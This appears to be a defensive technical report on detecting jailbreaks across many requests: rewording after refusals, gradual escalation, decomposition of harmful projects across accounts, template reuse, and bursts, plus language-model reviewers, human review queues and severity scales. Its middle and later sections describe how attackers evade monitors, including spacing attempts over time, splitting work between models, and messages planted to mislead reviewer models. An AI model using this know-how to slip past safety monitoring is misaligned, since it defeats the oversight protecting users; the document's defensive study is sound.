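Clio summarises each conversation separately, so its clusters don't show the order of the conversations. Suppose someone sends the innkeeper scene eleven times in an afternoon, rewording it after every refusal until the model answers. Ten summaries describe a role-play that the model declined, and one describes a role-play that it continued. The developer has to compare the eleven conversations to notice that one person was working on a jailbreak.

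This is one of five patterns that a developer can find only by combining requests. For each, it has to decide whose requests to combine, what to measure and how far back to look. Reasonable choices might be:

| Pattern | Unit of analysis | Statistic | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording after refusals | Account | Similar refused prompts before one that the model answers | Hours to a week |
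| Gradual escalation | Turns of one conversation | Change in risk from turn to turn | The whole conversation |
| Harmful work in innocent pieces | Account or group of accounts | Combined suspicion of related requests | Days to weeks |
| One odd structure in many accounts | Group of accounts | Number of accounts that share it | Days to weeks |
| Sudden rise in one kind of prompt | Prompt family, across the whole service | Today's count compared with the usual count | A day |

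### Rewording until the model answers

If each version of a prompt has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker will get 19 refusals on average before the first success. A reviewer can compare the successful prompt with the refused version just before it to find the change that got it past the safeguard, which the harmful answer alone wouldn't reveal. Automated searches for jailbreaks tend to leave many flagged attempts, so developers have reason to monitor requests in batches as well as one at a time.

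OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a simple counter of this kind. The company rates requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If these requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. At present, OpenAI may restrict or block individual users for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

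This probably deters some attackers, but it isn't designed to find new techniques. The counter goes up when the classifier flags a request as risky, and the version that finally works may be the one it doesn't flag. To find that version, a developer has to search for a similar but unflagged prompt sent soon after the flagged ones.

The developer also needs to know which requests came from the same person. An app with thousands of users may send all their prompts through one account, so ten refusals could come from one person trying repeatedly or from ten people refused once each. OpenAI therefore recommends, but doesn't require, that apps attach a stable code for each user to every request. OpenAI can then block one person instead of the whole app. It can't currently unblock a code, so a code blocked by mistake stays blocked.

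### Escalation within a conversation

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector has to use the history of the conversation when a user works towards a forbidden subject step by step. The simplest way is to score the whole conversation again after every turn (a user's message and the model's reply) and look for a rise in the score. This takes more computation as the conversation grows. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) mentions a method that reduces this work by condensing the conversation into a single prompt before classifying it. The method cut the text to be processed by 94.6% and had a recall of 93.8%.

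*Peak + Accumulation* also cites research suggesting that multi-turn jailbreaks work about as well as repeated single attempts. In that research, the success rate after $k$ attempts followed the curve

$$S(k) = A - B e^{-ck},$$

which rises quickly at first and then levels off at $A$. If this is generally true, escalation is partly retrying in another form, and a developer could catch much of it by measuring persistence.

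Ideally, developers would notice an escalating attack before the model gives a harmful answer. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tested whether they could detect such attacks early from the shape of the conversation. They computed an embedding for each message, treated the conversation as a path from one embedding to the next, and measured properties such as the path's length and directness. Their data came from 7,525 automated attacks on four open models. All the attacks used the same escalation method, and each stopped when it succeeded or after eight turns.

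A classifier trained on these measurements separated successful attacks from failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.991, where 0.5 is chance. But this score mostly reflected conversation length, because successful attacks lasted 3.3 turns on average and every failed attack lasted eight. When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut them all to the first six, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61.

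This signal is weak, and it may not be the one a developer needs, because the test compared successful attacks with failed ones rather than comparing attacks with ordinary conversations. The correction for length also removed nearly nine in ten of the successful attacks, because they had ended before the sixth turn. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, did worse on the shortened conversations, scoring 0.57 on six turns and 0.49 on four, but it was built to recognise harmful content, not to predict which attacks would succeed.

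The length problem is likely to affect other detectors. If the jailbreaks in a training set are longer than the harmless conversations, a detector can score well by flagging long conversations. On live traffic, it would then flag harmless long conversations, such as those of people editing a novel.

### Harmful work in innocent pieces

In an attack called decomposition, an attacker divides a harmful project into requests that are each acceptable, then combines the answers. This gets around the safeguards without a jailbreak template. The model may be right to answer every request, so the developer has nothing to re-test or add to a classifier's training data and has to look for the project across the requests instead.

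*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) cites a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. Attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty targets, dividing the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

To study such attacks, Brown and colleagues built one that spread a hacking exercise across many accounts. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor, which judges each conversation separately, caught it only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. They then built a monitor that keeps a record across accounts:

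1. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system computes an embedding of the request and its context, and compares it with the centres of existing clusters. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates.
4. If the $k$ highest scores in a cluster add up to more than a threshold, and enough of them are individually suspicious, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

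Several mildly suspicious requests can trigger a review even if none would do so alone. Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request, so the system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

The researchers hid the attacks in harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
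|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With record across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With record across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Keeping a record clearly helped, but the test was much easier than detecting jailbreaks in live traffic. The running example has about 10,000 harmless conversations for each jailbreak, and Brown and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, a developer would refuse about 147,000 of 10 million harmless conversations a day. The developer could use the same clusters offline with a much stricter threshold, but would then catch fewer attacks.

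Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They point out that a piece of a harmful project is harmful only because one person will combine it with the others outside the service. Three strangers who each need one piece can produce the same logs as an attacker with three accounts. If nothing connects the accounts, even careful reading of the logs can't distinguish the two cases.

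They tested this on 91 programming tasks that models refuse, using 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. Each defence was allowed to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten defences stopped the attacks within these limits, not even one with exact information about which piece each request would supply. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the defences that stayed within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

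The two results are compatible. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web tasks, so the pieces of an attack could resemble each other more than they resembled the background traffic. Sun and colleagues included harmless users who wanted the same things as the attackers, and their adapted version of Brown's monitor blocked nothing at its chosen threshold. Live traffic probably lies between these two cases, but neither study measures where. Sun and colleagues say it would help to have evidence from outside the text, such as reliable links between accounts, or to impose a cost for opening new accounts. Both measures make the service less private or harder to join.

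### One structure in many accounts

Copies of a jailbreak template are easier to connect than the pieces of a harmful project split across requests, because the copies resemble each other and few innocent users need them. Brown and colleagues found this when six people spent two months attacking their monitor and produced more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. The monitor was designed to catch split projects, but it also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks because the attackers kept reusing variants when they changed accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then leveled off.

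The attackers also found two weaknesses. Changing the vocabulary could scatter one attack over several clusters, so the researchers made the monitor check a group of nearby clusters instead of only the nearest. Ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory and cause false alarms long afterwards, so the final version ranks its evidence and removes duplicates.

The shared structure doesn't have to be harmful in itself, as in Clio's cases of coordinated accounts. The developer needs to know whether more accounts share it than chance would explain. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which many accounts cooperate to copy a model by querying it. No account sends more queries than usual, so the evidence is in how the accounts relate to each other. The detector examines one week at a time and may raise a false alarm in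 at most 1% of weeks, or about once every two years.

The paper sets the detector's threshold using earlier weeks, as a real service would have to. It separately reports any results from thresholds chosen on the test weeks, which can make a detector look better than it is. But the 50 cooperating accounts make up 14% to 50% of each test group, whereas they would make up only 0.05% of 100,000 accounts on a real service.

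### Is fifteen flags in a day surprising?

When somebody publishes a jailbreak template, its use may rise suddenly. Suppose the innkeeper family has averaged 4 flags a day and today gets 15. If flags arrive independently at a steady average rate $\lambda$, the number on any day follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(X = k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}.$$

With $\lambda = 4$, the chance of 15 or more is

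$$P(X \ge 15) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{14} \frac{4^k e^{-4}}{k!} \approx 0.00002,$$

or about 1 in 50,000. A developer who watched only this family would expect such a day about once in 137 years.

Suppose the developer tests 5,000 families every day, each averaging 4 flags. Even if nothing unusual is happening, it should expect $5{,}000 \times 0.00002 = 0.1$ false alarms a day, or one every ten days, which is manageable. If it lowered the threshold to 10 flags, it would get about 41 false alarms a day.

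The Bonferroni correction, a common method, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a given day below 5%, each family's test can have a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 100,000. Fifteen flags are then no longer enough, and a family needs at least sixteen to qualify.

Flags don't arrive independently. One person may retry a prompt ten times in an hour, so a family can have many quiet days and a few very busy ones. Suppose the average is still 4 but the variance is 12, three times that of a Poisson distribution with the same average. The negative binomial distribution, which is often used for such clumped counts, gives very different results from the Poisson.

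| Threshold | False alarms a day, independent flags | False alarms a day, clumped flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10 flags | 41 | 376 |
| 15 flags | 0.1 | 69 |
| 20 flags | 0.00005 | 12 |

With clumped flags, the developer would need a threshold of 33 to get back to one false alarm every ten days. Counting accounts instead of flags removes much of the clumping. The developer should also adjust the expected count for total traffic. If traffic doubles after a model release, a family that used to average 4 flags will average 8, and will reach 15 on about 1.7% of days.

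A daily test is poor at finding slow growth. If the family rises from 4 flags a day to 6 and stays there, no single day looks odd, since about 21% of days would have 6 or more flags even at the old rate. Over 30 days, however, the developer would count about 180 flags instead of 120, and a count that high has less than a one in a million chance under the Poisson model at the old rate. It makes sense to run both daily and monthly tests.

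Burst detection compares a template's flags with its usual rate, and a new template has no usual rate. Assuming a small one would make almost every new template look alarming. For new templates, a developer could instead use a simple rule, such as reviewing a template once five accounts have used it. Burst detection is better at showing when a known template has spread or begun to work again.

### Missing attempts and innocent probers

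All these signals need several connected requests. According to The Stack, Anthropic's Douglas wrote that anomalous activity is "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour", but an attacker can spread attempts over a longer period. If someone makes one attempt a week, a seven-day counter never gets past one, and even the 30-day retention rule leaves only four or five attempts to compare. If someone divides the attempts between two companies' models, each company has only part of the evidence and no easy way to get the rest.

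Attackers who practise on another model first may leave no refusals to count. Splitting a project between models also leaves a gap in the evidence. In Brown and colleagues' attack, an open model planned the project and gave the pieces to a stronger commercial model to complete, so the commercial model's developer would see the pieces but not the plan. The open model solved none of the hardest exercises alone, but between 36.7% and 40% with this help.

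Ordinary users also collect false flags, roughly in proportion to how many requests they send. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a company that sends 10,000 harmless requests a day will get about ten false flags daily, while someone who sends 20 a day will get about one every seven weeks. A fixed limit of ten flags would therefore mostly catch large customers. The developer can instead compare each account's flags with the number expected for its volume, using the same Poisson calculation. It should also track the total number of flags, because an attacker may send many ordinary requests from the same account, which raises the expected number.

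A high volume of suspicious requests doesn't always mean that the sender is an attacker. Biologists ask about dangerous organisms for good reasons, and OpenAI has a special access programme for some of them. Professional safeguard testers send hundreds of reworded prompts, as an attacker would. The developer can keep a list of its own testers and bug bounty participants, but the list won't include an independent researcher who never contacted the company. Blocking her account would be a mistake, but the developer still needs to read any of her prompts that worked.

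## Language models as first reviewers of flagged conversations

Every method so far flags suspicious conversations that somebody has to read. In the running example, 997 of the 10,996 daily flags are for real jailbreaks, so people who read them all would spend most of their time on harmless conversations. A developer can have a language model read the flagged conversations first. Reading a day's flags would cost about $5 at the price Tamkin and colleagues estimated for a small model, so the developer could afford a much larger one.

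If the reviewer model keeps 90% of the real jailbreaks and 5% of the false flags, it forwards about 897 jailbreaks and 500 harmless conversations. Precision rises from 9% to 64%, and people have about an eighth as many conversations to read. But the model discards about 100 real jailbreaks. The 90% and 5% rates are assumptions, and some published results are much worse.

A reviewer model can judge whether a flag is right, describe the technique the user tried, or summarise many flagged conversations for a person. If it wrongly rejects a flag, developers miss the jailbreak. If it describes a new technique as a known one, they may think they have already fixed it. Its summary can also leave out the wording that identifies a jailbreak template, even if it judged every conversation correctly.

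Running these jobs separately makes sense. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that accuracy drops slightly when a model applies several policies at once, and the same may happen when it does several jobs at once.

### From a written policy to a verdict

The model needs a policy and the conversation to judge a flag. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download, for this kind of work. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier is trained on labelled examples and never given the policy, so the developer has to retrain it when the rules change. The new models read the policy every time, so a developer who learns of the innkeeper scene at noon can add a paragraph about it and recheck the day's flags that afternoon.

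The user guide recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and a few short borderline examples. Early tests suggested that a policy of 400 to 600 tokens works best. The policy goes into the system message, the part of the prompt reserved for the operator's instructions, and the conversation goes into the user message.

Most moderation policies describe forbidden content, but a policy for finding jailbreaks must also cover how the prompt relates to the answer. A play about an innkeeper breaks no rule, and a model that answers a plainly worded harmful question hasn't been jailbroken. The policy could have the reviewer check whether the answer gives help the developer meant to block, and whether part of the prompt seems to be there only to obtain that help.

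The model returns its verdict in a fixed format that other software can read. This format adds fields for evidence and technique to those in OpenAI's example.

| Field | Entry for an innkeeper conversation |
|---|---|
| Violation | Yes |
| Rules | The rules on computer break-ins and on disguised requests |
| Evidence | One sentence copied from the prompt and one from the answer |
| Technique | A fictional expert answers questions; matches no known template |
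| Confidence | Medium |
| Rationale | The traveller asks for working instructions and the innkeeper gives them |

Software then routes the conversation. It might send violations the model is confident about to an urgent queue and doubtful ones to an ordinary queue, and discard the rest. The developer should check the model's stated confidence against human decisions before relying on it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites research showing that safety models tend to be overconfident, and that their confidence becomes less reliable on jailbreaks.

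OpenAI uses a similar internal model called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers select the relevant conversations and Safety Reasoner examines them. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, but nobody has that many examples of a new jailbreak technique.

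The idea of using language models as first reviewers dates from at least 2023, when OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* proposed using GPT-4 to apply written policies and help improve them. Experts would label a few examples, have GPT-4 label the same ones, and look for unclear rules where the labels differed. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator?*, GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones.

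### Summarising the summaries

Reviewing each conversation separately can't show that many of them are related. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem when Claude began to operate computers. A request to click a button might come from someone testing a website or from someone faking clicks on adverts, and a single request may not be enough to tell which.

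Their method has two stages:

1. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on how that person uses Claude. It lists possible harms and cites typical interactions.

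The instructions also define levels of harm, with examples, and the model assigns each report a level. Anthropic uses the levels to decide which reports people should read. If a reviewer agrees that a report suggests a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

Clio looks for patterns across many users, while this system examines one user closely. A developer searching for jailbreaks could also run the second stage on a jailbreak family. It would then produce one report on forty innkeeper conversations from forty accounts, and a person could check the report by reading three or four of the conversations.

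Anthropic's staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine harm. A report based on forty summaries would include one or two inaccurate ones on average, which is probably tolerable. Sumers and colleagues found the reports "highly reliable" in practice but gave no figure.

These tests don't show whether a summary preserves the wording of a template. A 300-word innkeeper scene would fill most or all of a summary, so the model will probably describe it only as a role-play about hacking, as Clio might. The developer could have the model copy a distinctive passage from the prompt into each summary.

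### How accurate are reviewer models?

OpenAI's 2025 safety report *ChatGPT Agent* describes a similar two-stage system. A fast classifier selects anything related to biology, and a reasoning model then classifies it as dangerous or not. On difficult cases labelled by biology experts, the reasoning model had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%.

That precision is close to the 64% in the running example, but the two aren't comparable without the test's base rate. If half of the test cases were dangerous, the model would have wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones, compared with the 5% assumed above. However, OpenAI chose borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version for the test, and it accepted more false positives to catch more dangerous cases. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside review, called the monitor moderately robust but warned that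 sophisticated users might do better against it.

The accuracies reported for gpt-oss-safeguard understate how often it applies an individual policy correctly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. OpenAI gave the models several policies with each text and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. With ten policies, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score about 46% if its errors were independent.

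Some studies find that models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), model judges and human annotators gave the same score on a five-point harm scale to 86.7% of final answers, while pairs of humans did so for 84.3%. The sample had only 80 examples, though, and not all of them were final answers. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), agreement on whether answers were safe had a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.84 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

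A judge model can agree with people much less about some models' answers than about others. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that one judge, GPT-4.1 mini, agreed poorly with people about answers from two of the five models it tested. On the same two models, two newer judges differed by about 30% in how many attacks they counted as successful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that how much judges disagree also depends on the safety criterion and the kind of harm.

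*A Coin Flip for Safety* comes closer than these tests to triage, where the reviewer reads only what another system has already flagged. The researchers attacked four open models, used an automated judge to pick out harmful answers, and had people label 6,642 of them, of which only 1,437 (about 22%) were labeled harmful. Four other judge models then rated a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average did only slightly better than guessing. Changing the threshold didn't help much.

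In the running example, a reviewer that guessed at random would discard half of the jailbreaks and leave precision at 9%. The judges in that study were small by current standards, however, and some were several years old. Newer models should do better, although a 2026 study suggests that they still have trouble with false flags.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues had several current models apply a full written policy to posts from Bluesky, a social network. People labelled the same posts. The table shows results for a Gemini 3.5 model. Its last column is calculated from the study's rounded figures.

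| Posts | Broke the rules, according to people | Of those, flagged by the model | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 67% | 1.5% |
| Unlabelled, but similar to labelled posts | 34.6% | 87% | 12% |
| Already labelled by Bluesky | 83.7% | 97% | 68% |

The model rarely flagged random harmless posts, but it agreed with about two-thirds of Bluesky's mistakes. If a reviewer kept 97% of the real jailbreaks and 68% of the false flags in the running example, it would forward about 7,800 conversations, only 12% of which would contain a jailbreak. A developer that measured its reviewer's false positive rate on ordinary traffic would expect far better results.

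This result is probably too pessimistic for AI conversations. Bluesky's labels come from both software and human moderators, so its mistakes may be harder to recognise than those of a simple filter. Majumdar and colleagues were also judging social media posts, where people often disagree about what counts as rude or sexual. But the result supports the earlier warning that a second check often makes the same mistakes as the first.

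Adding specific rules and exceptions to the policy's short descriptions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and made them more accurate overall. Giving the models examples of earlier decisions instead of the policy worked about as well at best, but took about three times as long and cost three times as much on the commercial models. A specialised safety model did worse than the general model it was based on, even with the full policy. A developer should therefore test whether its reviewer follows a new policy before relying on it.

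### When the conversation addresses the reviewer

A reviewer model reads text written by the person it is judging. A user who expects the conversation to be reviewed can include a message for the reviewer, such as a claim that the conversation is an approved test. A human reviewer would probably ignore the message or become suspicious, but a language model may treat it as an instruction.

Putting the policy in the system message and the conversation in the user message is meant to prevent this. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to follow the system message when the two conflict. In one test, OpenAI used user messages designed to make the models say a phrase that the system message forbade. The larger model passed 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both below the scores of the models they were based on. OpenAI ran this test in ordinary chat, so the models may do better or worse when classifying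 conversations. It also didn't test putting everything in one message, so we don't know how much the separation helps.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a study in which some automated attacks made judge models classify every harmful answer as safe. Splitting the text differently before the judge reads it, or having several judges vote, only partly protected against the attacks. Anthropic keeps the exact prompt for its first-stage summaries secret to make such attacks harder, but an attacker may not need the exact wording.

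A false claim can also spread through summaries. If the first model repeats a user's claim that the work is an approved test, the second model reads it as part of a trusted summary. The developer could have the first model attribute every such claim to the user, and could also send any conversation that seems to address a reviewer directly to a person, since few ordinary users would write to a reviewer.

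### Shared blind spots

A prompt that jailbreaks the monitored model may also work on a reviewer from the same model family. Clio's concern score has the same weakness. Anthropic generated its computer-use summaries with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, apparently the same version whose actions it was monitoring.

Using a different company's model may not solve the problem, because different models can make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong. On answers that all the other judges had got wrong, three of the judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Averaging the judges' scores didn't fix this. The study didn't test whether a judge shares more blind spots with models from its own family, so a different model might still help.

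Giving the reviewer different information may help more. For instance, it could see the answer without the scene and judge whether the answer contains working instructions for breaking into a computer. This would keep the reviewer from reading any message hidden in the prompt, though it could miss answers that make sense only when read with their prompts. The probe described earlier could also serve as an independent check.

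### Invented reasons and old categories

A reviewer model's explanation may describe the conversation inaccurately. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that differ from the policy the model was given. A person who reads only the explanation could dismiss a real jailbreak because of something the user never said.

A verdict is easier to check when the model has to quote the conversation. Software can search the conversation for each quoted sentence and reject the verdict if any is missing. It can also check the cited rule numbers against the policy. These checks catch invented evidence but not misinterpretations of real sentences. OpenAI recommends asking for rule citations, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a smaller model that names the categories a text violates, but neither measures how many mistakes this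 prevents.

When a model reviewing conversations has to choose from a list of techniques, it may put a new technique in a familiar category, as GPT-4 may have done when it labelled tactics for *WildTeaming at Scale*. Majumdar and colleagues found that two models each cited only about half of the 177 rules in Bluesky's policy when explaining their decisions on posts Bluesky had already labelled. Many of the other rules may not have applied to the posts, but the models could also have been relying on a few familiar ones.

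The developer can ask the model to describe the technique before showing it the list of categories, and include "none of these" as a choice. If the model then labels a prompt a known jailbreak but the text matches no stored template, a person should look at it. Sumers and colleagues told their model to flag obvious harm even if the instructions didn't mention it, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. This is encouraging, but it involved a new kind of harm, and a new way of disguising a request may be harder to notice.

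### Checking what the reviewer discarded

Published checks focus on what the model kept. Anthropic's random sample comes from users whose reports already looked suspicious. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only the answers that the first judge had marked as harmful, because most of the others were refusals. Such checks can measure how many false flags remain, but not how many jailbreaks the model discarded.

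A developer can estimate how many jailbreaks the reviewer discards by having people read a random sample of the discarded conversations. In the running example, the reviewer discards about 9,600 conversations, including 100 jailbreaks. A sample of 300 would contain about three jailbreaks on average and have a 96% chance of containing at least one. This takes much less reading than searching unflagged traffic, where jailbreaks are far rarer.

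The audit is less reliable for finding new techniques. If five of the day's flagged jailbreaks use a new technique that the reviewer doesn't recognise, it will probably discard all five, even though it keeps 90% of jailbreaks overall. An audit sample of 300 would have about a 15% chance of containing any of them.

The developer can improve these odds by looking for discarded conversations that resemble confirmed jailbreaks. In the Bluesky study, people found violations in 34.6% of the unlabelled posts most similar to labelled ones, about 13 times the rate in random posts. This works well for finding other uses of a known template, but less well for finding a template that the reviewer rejects every time.

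For those, the developer could retest every conversation the reviewer discards, using the method Piet and colleagues designed. Ten test questions for each conversation would require about 96,000 extra answers a day, less than 1% of the answers the service already produces. The retest can miss jailbreaks too, but it doesn't depend on whether the reviewer believed the innkeeper.

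## Human review queues for flagged conversations

In the running example, the reviewer model forwards 1,397 conversations a day, and about 897 of them contain a jailbreak. People still have to decide which jailbreaks are new, how dangerous they are and what to change. While a conversation waits for a human reviewer, other users may be using the same jailbreak template to get answers.

### What enters the queue and who may read it

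Besides flagged conversations, a developer can add to the review queue groups of similar prompts that have suddenly grown, accounts that keep rewording refused prompts, and a random sample of unflagged traffic. Outsiders also send in reports. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it launched a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock.

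A researcher who reports a jailbreak can explain how it works, but a flagged conversation comes with no explanation. If a report and forty flagged conversations all involve the innkeeper scene, the developer should merge them into one case so that reviewers have both the explanation and evidence of how people use the template.

The access rules described earlier allow few people at Anthropic or OpenAI to read stored conversations, so a developer with a review backlog can't simply borrow engineers from another team for a week.

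### Staffing and delay

Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes per conversation and reads for seven hours a day.

| Queue | Conversations a day | Hours of reading | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 10,996 | 550 | 79 |
| After model triage | 1,397 | 70 | 10 |

Traffic continues at weekends, so if reviewers work five days a week, the developer must employ about 110 people for the first queue or 14 for the second. The three minutes are an assumption. A reviewer can dismiss a plain refusal in seconds but may need half an hour for a long conversation.

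Ten reviewers are barely enough to keep up with the queue. Each reads 140 conversations a day, so together they can read 1,400, and 1,397 arrive each day. If 140 extra conversations arrive on one busy day, the team needs about 47 days to catch up, or one day if it adds an eleventh reviewer.

Little's law, a basic result about queues, converts a backlog into a delay:

$$L = \lambda W,$$

where $L$ is the average number of conversations in the queue, $\lambda$ is the average number that arrive each day, and $W$ is the average number of days each one spends there. If the backlog stays at about 7,000 and 1,397 arrive each day, the average delay is $7{,}000 / 1{,}397$, or about five days. If people use the innkeeper scene forty times a week, they will use it about 29 more times during those five days.

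The law holds whatever order the reviewers read in, provided the backlog isn't growing without limit. If all conversations take about equally long to read, changing the order affects which conversations wait longer but not the average delay. For example, if reviewers read the most urgent 5% immediately, the other 95% wait about 5.3 days instead of five. To shorten the average, the developer has to hire more reviewers, speed up the reading or send fewer conversations to the queue.

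### Which conversations to read first

A classifier is usually most confident about prompts that resemble its training examples. If reviewers started with the conversations it is most confident about, they would begin with those most likely to be real jailbreaks, but they would tend to read old jailbreaks before new ones.

Suppose the developer has only four reviewers on duty, who can read 560 of the 1,397 conversations, and drops the rest at the end of the day. If five of the 1,397 use a new technique and score below the top 560, reviewers who work down the list by confidence will never read any of the five, however long the technique stays in use. Nearly everything they do read will be a real jailbreak, so their results will look excellent.

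If the developer instead gives 100 of the 560 places to conversations drawn at random from the rest of the list, the reviewers have about a 43% chance each day of reading at least one of the five. If five new ones arrive every day, the chance of reading at least one within a week is 98%. The reviewers no longer read 100 conversations from the lower end of the top 560, most of which would have repeated something they already knew.

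Developers can reserve other places in the queue for the conversations that are furthest from known jailbreak families. If a new technique looks different from the known ones, this finds it faster than random sampling. However, it will also pick up unusual but harmless conversations, such as a playwright's odd scene, and may miss a new technique described in familiar terms. Some places should also go to low-confidence conversations, especially those where the input filter found nothing but the answer check found harm.

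The review queue places filled at random are the only ones that don't depend on how a program classified the conversation. Some should therefore go to conversations that the reviewer model discarded, and some to unflagged conversations. Under a 30-day retention rule, human reviewers have to read the unflagged sample before the system deletes it.

### What the reviewer sees and decides

The reviewer needs the original prompt and answer, because a summary may leave out the wording that makes a template work. The reviewer also benefits from seeing the nearest known template with the shared text highlighted, the results of any retest, and the number of accounts that have sent something similar. If the screen opens with the reviewer model's verdict, a tired person may agree with it without checking. The developer can hide the verdict until the reviewer has entered a decision, and then ask about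 any disagreement.

A reviewer could choose among five decisions:

- The conversation is harmless, so the flag was a false positive.
- The answer is harmful, but the user asked plainly and the model should have refused.
- The user sent a known jailbreak, which joins its existing family.
- The user may have sent a new jailbreak, which goes on to retesting and a severity rating.
- The reviewer can't tell and passes the conversation to a specialist.

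Deciding what to do about the account is separate from deciding whether the jailbreak worked. An independent researcher may have found a real jailbreak without meaning any harm, and a person whose jailbreak failed may still be planning an attack.

Computer security shows why the last option is necessary. In its account of Fable 5's filters, Anthropic describes a category called high-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing code that exploits a flaw. Professionals do this work every day. They differ from criminals in who they are and whether they have permission, and the text of a conversation seldom proves either.

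The same category includes finding software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. A reviewer can't recognise these by careful reading alone, because it also takes knowledge of what the other models can do. To rate the Amazon bypass, Anthropic tried the exploit demonstration on eight other models and spent about two weeks reviewing the report with the government and other partners.

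Three minutes may be long enough for a reviewer to decide that a conversation needs a specialist, but not to finish the case. If reviewers escalate only 1% of the queue, or 14 conversations a day, and each takes a specialist two hours, the developer needs four more specialists on duty.

### Two scales for severity

Once reviewers confirm that a jailbreak works, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

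- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique.

A draft scale followed within days. Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

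Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, if no fix will be ready soon, or if the jailbreak combines dangerously with another open finding. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic's examples include a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a database attack found in common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

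The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own framework in November 2026, with nearly the same four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain and scope make up a severity score, ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up a likelihood score, and the two scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

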